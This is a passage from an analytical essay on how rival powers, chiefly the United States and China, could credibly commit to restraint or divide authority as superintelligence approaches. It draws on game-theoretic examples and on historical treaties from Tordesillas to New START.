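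Their model shows why uncertainty matters so much. If the promise reveals nothing about the American government's type, China does better to wait as long as

p ≤ c / V

where p is the probability that the United States will trample it, c is the cost of a preventive war and V is what China would lose by being trampled. With a war cost of 10 and a loss of 100, China can tolerate a 10 percent risk. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an American government with a decisive advantage would abuse it. If China is certain that the United States will get the advantage, it attacks. If it puts the chance of that at 30 percent too, the total risk is 9 percent and it waits.

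The more China would lose in a war, the less it needs to trust the United States. If fighting a nuclear power meant a loss of 60 rather than 10, China would wait even at a 59 percent risk of being crushed. So a promise might only have to move China from near-certainty that it will be crushed to serious doubt. This is the best argument for the weaker measures, since even several imperfect signals could create that doubt.

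Changes of leadership make the promise less credible. Suppose China is sure that the current American government is restrained but sees a 3 percent chance each year that it will turn aggressive. With a war cost of 10, China would accept the cumulative risk over three years (8.7 percent) but not over four (11.5 percent), so the promise would not last a full presidential term. A large deposit could also bind an aggressive successor, but only if the successor valued domination at less than the deposit.

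Hendrycks and Khoja have much less faith in promises. They write that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them, and that American assurances of peaceful intent would not comfort Russia. This is a good argument against relying on words, but it does not address deposits or locks. Their own proposal also needs some reassurance to work. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat changes an opponent's behaviour only if the opponent expects to be spared when it complies. If Washington thought China would sabotage its AI projects whatever it did, it would have no reason to slow down.

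Delaney is also doubtful. He struggles to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it afterwards, and notes that it has sometimes overthrown governments it saw as a challenge to its core interests. But he points out that a state able to crush a rival may not find it worthwhile. A confrontation could divert resources from explosive economic growth and sacrifice trade with China. If some Chinese warheads survived, the United States could also lose several cities.

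China could take some comfort from this, because the less domination is worth, the smaller the penalty needed to deter it. But Delaney adds that Washington might still want to weaken the Chinese Communist Party while it could, in case China caught up later. It would have less reason to do so if it expected its advantage to be permanent.

### Restraint while rivals can still hit back

Other proposals from 2026 try to stop rivals from becoming so unequal. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr wants the United States to turn its promise not to attack China's AI into formal doctrine. He also wants it to visibly limit its use of new AI capabilities, so that other countries do not conclude that it means to subjugate them. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

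Mazarr's plan depends on each country keeping enough ways to retaliate that none could expect to get away with an attack. If he is right that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, the power shift problem is much milder, because a state that broke its pledges could still be punished. If he is wrong, the pledges he proposes would be about as weak as those of 1972.

In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller use the Cold War nuclear rivalry as a model. They recall that both superpowers feared a surprise attack in the 1950s. By the late 1960s, their arsenals could survive one, so leaders had more time to decide and crises became less intense. Frelinger and Mueller compare the path to AGI to shooting unmapped rapids, where much of the task is keeping the boat upright.

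A country that can survive the worst its rival might do needs the rival's promises less. But its resilience doesn't reassure the rival, so the parallel with the 1960s would hold only if China's deterrent also stayed secure.

In American foreign policy, "restraint" can also mean a strategy of fewer military commitments abroad and more investment at home. Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use the word this way in *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). They argue that nuclear deterrence keeps the United States safe and that China's pursuit of AI does not threaten American survival. They still want the United States to lead in AI, with lighter regulation to help its companies grow.

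This strategy does not promise to spare a weaker rival. It could still be good evidence of American aims, because a country bringing its forces home would look less like a future conqueror. But Lonergan and Jensen also describe the overseas raids and threats to seize territory in the first year of Trump's second term. China's leaders would probably give these more weight than a new clause in a model specification.

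In *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, two other RAND researchers, Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, study restraint in building AGI rather than in using it. In their game, each state first chooses how closely to supervise its own AI industry. The two states then repeatedly decide whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret, until AGI arrives. A state that does not know what its own companies are doing cannot prove that it is complying, so it cannot make a credible commitment even if it wants to.

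Sytsma and Moon also find that inspections become less effective at deterring cheating when AGI seems close, because little time is left to punish a cheat. At that stage, only arrangements that make a state's position after AGI depend on its conduct beforehand may still deter cheating. Chips held in escrow abroad could be one such arrangement. They recommend creating these arrangements early, while the threat of punishment can still enforce them. The United States would therefore have to give up its deposit before it was sure that it needed to, while China could still punish it for refusing.

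## How could rival powers divide or share authority?

If the stronger side only promises restraint, the weaker side has to rely on it still wanting to keep that promise later. A settlement could instead give each side something of its own now, such as recognised control of a territory, a veto in a joint institution or a share of the resources in space. Rivals would accept such a division only if each preferred a certain share to a chance of winning everything.

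### Why a sure share can beat a gamble

Suppose two powers could compete for 100 units of resources. The winner would take all of them, and the stronger power has a 60 percent chance of winning. Suppose also that returns diminish, so the first 50 units matter more to each side than the next 50. A square root is a simple way to represent this, making 100 units worth 10 and 50 units worth about 7.1.

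| | Stronger side | Weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| Contest for everything | 0.6 × √100 = 6 | 0.4 × √100 = 4 |
| Agreed 60/40 split | √60 ≈ 7.7 | √40 ≈ 6.3 |

Both sides do better with the split, even if the contest would destroy nothing. The stronger side needs at least 36 units to do as well as it would in the contest, because √36 is 6, and the weaker side needs at least 16. Any split that gives the stronger side between 36 and 84 units therefore suits both.

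If each unit is worth as much as the last, the stronger side needs at least 60 units to accept a deal and the weaker side needs at least 40. The only split both would accept is then 60–40, and neither side gains from it unless fighting would itself cause losses, as in Fearon's model.

Diminishing returns seem a fair assumption for governments that want safety and prosperity. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that powerful AI would create a "massive surplus that can satisfy everyone". A country that could cure its diseases and end its poverty with half of that surplus would gain much less from the other half. But a government that wanted to spread its ideology to as many people as possible might value every unit equally, and a ruler who cared mainly about supremacy might value the last units most. If the value to each side rose with the square of its share, the stronger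 side would demand 77 units and the weaker 63, so no split could satisfy both.

A settlement also has to specify who keeps the weapons and what happens if the parties grow at different rates. The main forms differ on both points:

| Form | What the parties divide | Who holds hard power | If one party outgrows the other | Who has little say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres by territory | Land and authority over its people | Each party | The larger may demand a new division | Smaller states and people inside each sphere |
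| Spheres by function | Activities, such as civilian and military AI | Each party | The rules may hold while the balance shifts | States and companies outside the group |
| Shares of space | Orbits, energy and materials | Whoever can reach them | A share stays the same size but becomes harder to defend | States without rockets |
| Joint AI project | Votes and benefits | The project, or the state that hosts it | Fixed votes stop matching population and wealth | Non-members |
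| World authority | Seats, powers and quotas of compute | The authority, checked by its members | Members have to renegotiate quotas | Members that others outvote |
| Technology for restraint | Knowledge | Each party at first, then mostly the leader | The bargain fails if the gap gets too wide | Third states |

### Spheres by territory

A sphere of governance is a territory, function or stock of resources over which one party has authority that the others recognise. The simplest territorial division would follow existing borders. The United States and China would each govern AI at home, and neither would use it to undermine the other's government.

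That last term may matter most to Beijing. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that if China's leaders believed America would not use AI to intrude on other countries' dominion, they would have more room to take precautions. If they saw American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's power at home, they might cut corners on safety or even go to war.

Dividing authority along existing borders would leave the hardest cases unresolved. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, Beijing claims the island, and Washington arms it. Whichever side got Taiwan in its sphere could cut off the other's chip supply. AI services also cross borders easily, so the parties would have to decide who governs an American model that runs in a Malaysian data centre and serves customers in Indonesia.

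The two powers might instead divide other countries between them by controlling access to AI. A great power offers a country advanced AI on exclusive terms in return for natural resources or manufacturing capacity, and its rival loses a market. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment describes this strategy in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He thinks it was clearly the purpose of the Biden administration's rules, since abandoned, on which countries could import large numbers of chips. China learned similar lessons from its Belt and Road infrastructure deals.

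Blocs of this kind are spheres of influence that the rival still contests. Under a settlement, each side would recognise the other's sphere and agree not to lure away its clients. This would remove a cause of conflict between the leaders but also take away the clients' best bargaining tool, the threat to change sides.

Unequal growth could upset any of these arrangements. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 percent a year while China's grows by 100 percent. After ten years, the American economy would be about nine times as large as China's.

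Suppose the two powers started as equals and split a disputed resource of 100 units in half. Suppose also that each side valued its share at the square root of the number of units it held, and that its chance of winning a later contest equalled its share of their combined output. The United States would be satisfied with its half until its chance of winning passed 71 percent, after about four years. By the tenth year, it would have a 90 percent chance and would want about 82 units.

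Secure nuclear weapons could make the division last longer. If a war would destroy half of the resource, even a side certain to win would end up with only the 50 units it already had. Spheres are therefore most stable if each party can still hurt the other badly, however unequal their economies become.

The parties could also try to advance together. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a deal in which the United States and China set a common ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) stress that it is a proposal, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's writers, says progress under the deal would take perhaps a decade instead of a single year (Axios, *First look*, 2026). A stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025),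 would stop work on superintelligence altogether.

Equal AI would not guarantee equal growth, because one country might automate its factories much faster than the other. Plan A therefore confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. Alternatively, the faster-growing country could share its output. If the two economies started out equal and the United States grew 150 percent a year while China grew 100 percent, the United States could keep them equal by giving China 10 percent of its output every year. It is hard to imagine Congress approving this, and China would have to trust that the payments would continue.

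Matched progress would benefit China more than the United States, according to both Astral Codex Ten and Leicht. Astral Codex Ten argues that China would plausibly accept it, because China is losing the race and a tie would be an improvement. Leicht thinks the United States would almost certainly refuse a symmetrical slowdown, which would hurt it more because it has bet its strategy on advanced AI while China is catching up in chips. The United States would therefore agree only if it feared something worse than a tie, such as losing control of its own AI or provoking an attack.

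Recognised spheres could also protect terrible governments. If a dictatorship had loyal AI police and a guarantee against outside interference, its people might never be free. The danger would be greater if the settlement gave the dictatorship a permanent share of space, where far more people might one day live than on Earth.

The parties could agree on minimum standards inside every sphere, such as a right to leave and a ban on torture and slavery. Working out the precise limits of the ban might take advanced superintelligence, according to the space supplement to *AI 2040 Plan A*, as quoted in a comment on the plan. A right to leave is easier to define, but people could use it only if another sphere let them in. Dictators might also reject any standard that gave a rival an excuse to intervene.

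### Spheres by function

Rivals can also divide authority by activity. A joint body might control the most dangerous AI research while each country governs all other uses of AI in its own territory. This would require less agreement about borders. But AI makes activities hard to separate, since a system that plans deliveries for a supermarket can also plan them for an army.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" in which the leading states and companies would agree to keep AI in weapons separate and visibly different from civilian AI. Military systems might have to use separate hardware, carry a digital mark and make decisions that people can understand. Members would check one another's systems and apply stricter rules to outsiders. Outsiders would have to adopt the cartel's standards to get advanced military AI or security guarantees.

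Vaynman and Volpe point out that governments have created such differences before. In the early 1960s, American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets had similar launch sites. By the 1970s, observers could tell the two apart because the missiles were in hardened underground silos and the space rockets were still above ground. The rockets' designers cared more about payload than about surviving an attack.

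One proposal is to form a cartel rather than let one or two superpowers set the rules, because too many states have serious AI capabilities and companies may matter as much as governments. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, since members could win government contracts and keep access to markets that shut out non-members.

The cartel would make surprises less likely, but it would not limit how many weapons anyone built. It would also miss civilian AI that strengthens an army indirectly, for example by designing better batteries or running a drone factory. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the major powers will reach important milestones at about the same time and that commercial incentives will keep breakthroughs public. The second assumption already looks doubtful because American laboratories are becoming more secretive.

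### Shares of space

Nobody owns the Moon, the asteroids or the sunlight that misses the Earth, so rivals could divide them without either giving up anything it has. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty limits how they could do so, because it forbids states to claim sovereignty over any part of outer space, put nuclear weapons in orbit or build military bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* describes the treaty as an eventual result of the space race.

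The United States and China are both parties to the Outer Space Treaty, so openly dividing space into territories would require a new treaty or a withdrawal, which takes a year's notice. The treaty is less clear about whether companies may extract materials and sell them. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own what they extract. The treaty also has no formula for sharing resources, a gap that will matter more as space becomes cheaper to reach.

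Some of the best orbits could become crowded long before anyone mines an asteroid. Launching a kilogram cost roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle and costs under $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, according to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*. Google, SpaceX and Nvidia are all working on AI computing in orbit. Leicht's *Escape Velocity* notes that the start-up Starcloud already runs an advanced chip there and plans 88,000 satellites with 20 gigawatts of computing power, about 21 times the power of Colossus 2. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) calls space a finite resource and says it needs new international rules to prevent conflict.

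The choice of rule would make an enormous difference:

| Rule for sharing | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 4% | 17% | 79% |
| By present economic output, at market exchange rates | 26% | 17% | 57% |
| Equally among UN members | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Half to each of the two leaders | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The last rule would tempt the two leaders. But if value grows with the square root of a leader's share, a leader that accepted 25 percent instead of 50 would lose only 29 percent of the value, and it would have far fewer enemies. Because space is so large, a leader might lose very little by being generous.

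Plan A proposes auctions to decide who gets how many galaxies. An auction can give resources to whoever values them most, but bids also depend on how much money people already have. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that the wealth people happen to own before AGI would become permanent property rights in space. Some people would buy up others' galaxies, and there would be a permanent underclass, though a rich one by today's standards. Making shares unsellable or temporary would reduce this danger.

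Rivals would find it easiest to agree before anyone knew who would win. If each side valued its share at the square root of its size and had an even chance of winning all 100 units, it would accept as few as 25 instead. If the leader's chance rose to 95 percent, it would demand at least 90, and its rival would accept less than one. The weaker side therefore loses most by waiting. But even a generous early agreement would provide little security if only one side could later send ships to defend its share.

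### A joint AI project

Countries could build advanced AI together and divide the votes, instead of governing separate spheres. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government without anyone planning it. Its governing board would decide what the AI was trained to obey, and that AI would help build its successors. If progress became fast enough, the board would have power over everyone. They consider this possible but not certain, and their recommendations are tentative.

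Under one proposal, several democratic governments would run a project to develop advanced AI, rather than one government or company. If the project's board answered to a company's chief executive, that person could become a dictator. If several governments were in charge and one became authoritarian, the others could resist. The arrangement would be temporary, and members would be bound to renegotiate it after some years, when AI might help them design something better.

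Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* uses Intelsat as a model for how countries could share authority over an AI project. The United States and its partners set up this satellite consortium in 1964 under interim rules, which permanent rules replaced in 1973. The American participant began with about 61 percent of the votes. The paper leaves open what the voting shares in an AI project should be.

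MacAskill and Hadshar want each country to have a voting weight that is then fixed. If every country had one vote, each Icelander would have more than 800 times the voting power of each American. If every person had one vote, a country could take over by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Fixed weights prevent this but can become very unfair. If two members started with 60 and 40 percent of both the people and the votes, and the smaller one's population grew tenfold, it would have 87 percent of the people but still only 40 percent of the votes.

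They also doubt that the benefits of including every country would outweigh the drawbacks. The United States would be less likely to join, and most of the benefit of sharing power comes from avoiding rule by one person. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project.

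The counting argument is weak, because the seven billion people outside the coalition may have interests that no member shares. Excluding China is an even bigger problem for a settlement between rivals. A democratic coalition with the whole chip supply chain would be stronger than the United States alone, so Beijing would have more reason to fear it. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that outsiders might steal the models or attack, and want to offer them major benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty. Those guarantees would face the same difficulties as an American promise of restraint.

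The members would also need protection from their host. If all the data centres were in the United States, an American president could seize them after losing a vote. Members could reduce this risk by spreading the chips among several countries or by requiring keys from several governments to run the most powerful models.

### A world authority with an off switch

A world authority would include both superpowers and have power over each. It would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, so its members would have to make sure nobody could capture it.

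Multi-sovereign deterrence is a 2026 proposal for how rival powers could share authority over AI. An international organisation would run most of the world's advanced AI chips at a few sites far from cities. It would develop AI, monitor how members used it and share the resulting technologies. A minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could switch off the chips. If the shutdown failed, a state with suitable missiles could destroy the sites. Members would receive compute quotas that would gradually come to reflect population and need.

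A lower voting threshold stops more abuses but causes more false shutdowns. Suppose there are ten members, each with a 50 percent chance of recognising a real abuse and a 5 percent chance each year of wrongly seeing one. If any three can switch off the chips, they will stop about 95 percent of real abuses and cause a false shutdown in about 1 percent of years. If six must agree, false shutdowns almost disappear, but the members will stop only 38 percent of real abuses. These figures assume that members judge independently. In practice, allies would often vote together, and one superpower might control enough votes to switch off the chips whenever it was losing a dispute.

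The plan also depends on threats of missile strikes, which makes it risky in the same ways as MAIM. The United States would have to give up more than any other country, because a world body would take control of most of its companies' chips. A catastrophe might persuade Americans to accept this, but an institution designed in a panic would be less likely to have good safeguards.

### Technology in return for restraint

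A leader could also persuade its rival to stay out of the race by sharing what it learns. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a bargain similar to the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The follower stops its own research, and the leader shares one older discovery for each new one the leader makes, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side cheats, both return to racing permanently.

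Paying the follower to stop racing would not work as well as sharing technology with it. The follower could take a single large payment and keep racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once the follower was too far behind to compete, and the follower would foresee this. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the bargain. Accidents also become less likely because only one side is doing new research.

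In one of their examples, a state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of producing transformative AI. A leader working alone would need 25 periods on average. If the follower is one discovery behind, it prefers to race. If it is two behind, both sides accept the bargain. If it is three or more behind, the leader considers the follower too small a threat to share anything with it. Stafford and Trager call this pattern the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when minor advances are valuable enough that the follower would keep doing research however far behind it was. When they are worth less, a follower that is far behind may accept a deal or give up.

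Higher stakes can make a bargain more likely, because a leader with more to lose will share technology with a more distant follower. But the bargain does not limit what the leader does after it wins. In the example, the follower then loses 4 in every later period, compared with a research cost of 1 while the race lasts. A government might accept such a loss if it meant lower status or slower growth, but it would not accept the end of its independence. For China, the bargain would therefore need to include a later share of power.

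American policy has mostly done the opposite, using chip controls to try to keep China behind. Nobody knows how a lead of a few months in released AI systems corresponds to the gaps in this model, or whether the United States and China are still close enough for a deal.

### Middle powers and the risk of a deal over their heads

Washington and Beijing could decide the future of countries that took no part in the negotiations. Under Plan A, other states agree to follow the rules in return for AI access, data centres and a share of the wealth, but they have almost no vote. Astral Codex Ten calls even this a "nice gesture", since no other country can do much with AI on its own. It also describes the places outside the United States and China that make advanced chips as client states on "very short leashes".

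A ceiling on AI would require control over new chips, which the leading powers could not get without the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. These governments could demand guaranteed access or real votes in return for their cooperation. Their position would be strongest before a deal, while the leading powers still needed them and could not build the same chipmaking machines at home.

Leicht expects countries without frontier models to get most of the risks of AI and few of the benefits by default. Eventually they might be unable to resist a demand for land, resources or military bases. But even very capable AI needs factories, clinical trials and production plants to turn its ideas into medicines and machines. Other middle powers, such as European countries, Japan and South Korea, are good at this work and could offer it. Leicht advises them to modernise their factories and stop foreign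 investors from buying the most important ones.

He also suggests that they offer data-centre capacity to American companies in return for the same models that American customers get. The companies would then lobby Washington if it tried to cut off their foreign partners, as it did in June 2026. Computing in orbit could weaken this plan, because companies would need less land and electricity in friendly countries.

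Leicht thinks middle powers could fully protect themselves only by building a frontier model. He estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus about $100 billion for every six months of delay. A coalition of the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia could afford it, since the yearly cost would be less than half a percent of their combined output. But the project would need about three million advanced American chips and, at first, American coding tools, and Washington could refuse to supply either. Members might threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment in return. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen.

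A cheaper option is to get better at using AI that others have built, which makes a country richer but gives it little power over its suppliers. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also advises against trying to match the superpowers or become self-sufficient, but warns that dependence would expose a country's politics and culture, as well as its economy, to decisions made elsewhere.

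How much choice middle powers have will depend on what America and China do. If both restrict access to their best models, a country will have to choose a patron and prove that it is useful and can keep secrets. If both want to sell as much as possible, it can buy from each, much as India keeps ties with both sides. Leicht thinks the most awkward case would be if America restricted the best AI to close allies while China sold slightly worse AI cheaply to everyone. A country that chose the cheaper systems might later need the restricted ones for its defence.

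Poor countries have much less to bargain with. Few of them make anything the AI industry cannot get elsewhere, and AI may take over the office and software work that was supposed to make them richer. A share of outer space based on population would be worth a great deal to them, but they cannot force the leading powers to grant it.

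## How have agreements between great powers held up?

Great powers have often settled their rivalries over the heads of weaker countries. Six earlier attempts cover most of the forms an AI settlement might take:

| Agreement | Terms | What enforced it | How long it held | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Tordesillas, 1494 | Newly found lands west of an Atlantic line go to Castile (Spain), those east of it to Portugal | Royal oaths and each crown's ability to hurt the other | About 250 years, with changes | A new treaty replaced the line in 1750 |
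| Concert of Europe, 1815 | Great powers consult before changing Europe's borders | Fear of a hostile coalition and of revolution | 38 years without war between members | Crimean War, then Prussia's wars |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleship limits of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy | Fear that the United States would outbuild everyone | Until 1936 | Japan withdrew |
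| Spheres in Europe, 1944–45 | The Soviet Union dominates the east, and the Western allies the west and Greece | Armies on the spot, later nuclear weapons | About 44 years | Moscow stopped using force |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | A world body controls all dangerous atomic work, and the United States then gives up its bombs | Punishments that no state could veto | Never began | The Soviet Union refused |
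| US–Soviet and US–Russian arms control, 1972–2026 | Ceilings on missiles, later on warheads | Satellites, inspections and the threat of rearming | Over 50 years, with gaps | New START expired |

### When one side grew stronger

The Treaty of Tordesillas lasted longest, partly because neither side applied it strictly. The line ran from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Spain and Portugal promised to send ships within ten months to locate it, but the ships never sailed. In 1521 Magellan's expedition reached the Moluccas, the spice islands of present-day Indonesia. Both crowns claimed the islands, and nobody could measure longitude well enough to tell whose they were. In 1529 Charles V, who ruled Spain, sold his claim to Portugal for 350,000 ducats, although the islands fall in Portugal's half if the line is continued around the globe.

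In South America, Portuguese settlers moved far west of the line. The Treaty of Madrid abandoned it in 1750 and let each crown keep roughly what it occupied. France, England and the Netherlands had never accepted that two kingdoms could divide the world, and as they grew stronger they took much of North America, the Caribbean and the East Indies. An AI deal between Washington and Beijing would have the same weakness if a third country could catch up.

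Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia had defeated Napoleon, and in November 1815 they agreed to meet regularly. They admitted France three years later. This arrangement, the Concert of Europe, had no court, army or permanent staff. The historian Paul Schroeder argued in *Did the Vienna Settlement Rest on a Balance of Power?* (1992) that there was no such balance, because Britain and Russia were much stronger than the others, and that peace lasted because both mostly tolerated the independence of weaker states. This is probably the best precedent for American restraint, but neither Britain nor Russia could have conquered the other, so neither had a decisive strategic advantage to renounce.

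The Concert of Europe broke down when some of its members wanted to change the borders set in 1815. Napoleon III of France hoped to undo that settlement, and Prussia became strong enough to do it, defeating Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71.

The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships, which most admirals then considered the decisive weapon. By Angus Maddison's estimates, Japan's economy in 1922 was about a sixth the size of America's, yet the treaty allowed Japan 60 percent of America's battleship tonnage. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted because Japan could not afford a building race. The Americans also knew how far they could push him, because codebreakers under Herbert Yardley had read Tokyo's instructions to settle for 60 percent if the delegation could not get 70.

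The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies then competed in building them until a second treaty capped them in 1930. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. It still could not outbuild the United States, but officers who found the ratio humiliating had gained control of its navy. As in Patell and Guest's type shift problem, the treaty failed more because different officers controlled Japan's navy than because Japan's strength had changed.

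Leaving gave Japan little immediate advantage. The treaty required two years' notice, and battleships took years to build. The giant battleship *Yamato* joined the fleet in December 1941, seven years after Japan gave notice, and by then the United States had ordered a far larger navy.

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of the same year restricted missile defences so that both countries would stay vulnerable to retaliation. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles. New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each.

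Arms control survived the Soviet collapse, but once Russia was weaker, the United States had less reason to accept limits. It left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences. In 2019 it left the INF Treaty, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many such missiles as it liked.

New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) notes that its expiry left the two largest arsenals without a cap for the first time in over half a century. American officials want China in any replacement, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). China refuses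 three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller.

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that rivals can agree on arms control only when they do not need it. The superpowers' 1972 agreements are evidence against this, because the two were still bitter rivals. The deepest cuts to their nuclear arsenals fit his argument better, because they came when Mikhail Gorbachev was already ending the Cold War.

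On this evidence, settlements can survive a slow shift in power if the parties are willing to revise them. This fits Powell's model, in which a gradual shift leaves time for new bargains. None of the six settlements faced anything like the sudden jump in power that superintelligence might bring.

### The people inside a sphere

The Treaty of Madrid gave Portugal an area east of the Uruguay River with seven Jesuit missions and required the about 30,000 Guaraní living there to leave. When they refused, Spain and Portugal, rivals for 250 years, sent a joint army that killed about 1,500 of them in a single battle in 1756. The two crowns cancelled the treaty in 1761.

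The Concert gave very unequal treatment to the peoples it had assigned to foreign rulers. In 1815 the powers put the Belgians under the Dutch king. When the Belgians revolted in 1830, the powers met in London, accepted their independence and later guaranteed their neutrality. The Poles rose against Russia in the same year as the Belgian revolt, but no government came to their aid, and the tsar abolished their constitution. Every great power could tolerate Belgian independence, whereas a restored Poland would have taken land from three of them.

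Europe's division after the Second World War began with a cruder bargain than Yalta. Winston Churchill wrote in his memoirs that in October 1944 he passed Stalin a sheet of paper proposing 90 percent influence for the Soviet Union in Romania and 90 percent for Britain in Greece, and Stalin ticked it. At Yalta in February 1945, the Allies promised free elections in liberated Europe but agreed only to consult each other about keeping that promise. Poland's communists falsified the January 1947 election. Serhii Plokhy argues in *Yalta* (2010) that Roosevelt and Churchill conceded little that the Soviet army did not already control.

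Both sides mostly respected the division of Europe. Stalin gave Greek communists little help when British troops fought them in Athens in December 1944. Western governments did not intervene when Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956, in which about 2,500 Hungarians died and some 200,000 fled. Nor did they intervene when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. This restraint may well have prevented a third world war, but it left Eastern Europeans under dictatorship for four decades.

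The Soviet sphere in Eastern Europe collapsed partly because Gorbachev would not send troops when crowds filled the streets of Leipzig and Prague in 1989, and partly because the Soviet economy could hardly afford an empire any longer. A sphere policed by cheap, obedient AI could last longer.

### Has a leader ever given up a monopoly?

The United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly in June 1946, when it had about nine atomic bombs. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mines. Once controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Any state that broke the rules would face punishment, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council could not veto their own.

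Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own bomb project and admit inspectors while the United States was still armed. If the deal had collapsed, Moscow would have lost time and secrecy, while Washington would have lost almost nothing. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months, and work out controls separately. The United States would have disarmed without knowing whether a Soviet project was continuing in secret.

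Ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block it with its veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if the Americans had approached him earlier and more openly. A fairer sequence might also have failed because American scientists would still have known how to build bombs after giving up the ones they had, much as an AI company could delete a model and still know how to train another.

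Britain came closest to giving up supremacy voluntarily when, after leading the world at sea for over a century, it accepted naval equality with the United States at the Washington conference in 1922. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 capital ships. Half of them were unfinished, and completing those might have given the United States the strongest navy in the world. But supremacy would have been expensive for either country. Britain was in debt and did not expect to fight the Americans, and Congress was reluctant to pay for more battleships.

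South Africa, the only African state to have had nuclear weapons, dismantled its six bombs around 1990, as the Cold War and white rule were ending. The bombs had never been a decisive weapon against a great power. Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads in 1991, though Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine sent the warheads to Russia in return for written assurances about its sovereignty from Russia, Britain and the United States, signed in Budapest in 1994. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Any government asked to trade its bargaining power for similar promises is likely to think of Ukraine.

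No leading power has given up a monopoly on a weapon that it thought would let it dominate its rivals. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the United States between 1945 and 1949 is nearly the only state to have had such a monopoly.

### Why nuclear arms control is an imperfect guide

Nuclear limits were relatively easy to accept because each side had far more warheads than it needed. The Soviet Union had about 40,000 in 1986, so it could give up most of them and still have enough to retaliate after a first strike. Nobody has identified a comparable point at which more AI capability stops being useful. A state that agreed to a ceiling might be giving up medicines, economic growth and better defences along with weapons.

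Missiles are also military objects in government hands, whereas private companies build most advanced AI and sell it to ordinary customers. Biological weapons may be a better comparison, because they can be developed in much the same laboratories as medicines. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned them but had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history.

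AI also advances faster than missile technology did. A country could leave the ABM Treaty on six months' notice and New START on three, which was enough warning when a new missile took a decade to develop. In AI, six months could be as long as America's lead. If AI progress accelerated sharply, a country might announce its withdrawal and gain a decisive advantage before others could respond.

The superpowers agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, 23 years after the first Soviet bomb, when neither expected to win the race. Today's AI talks, by contrast, are taking place while one side is ahead and hopes to stay there. In that respect they look more like the 1946 talks on controlling atomic energy, when only the United States had the bomb.

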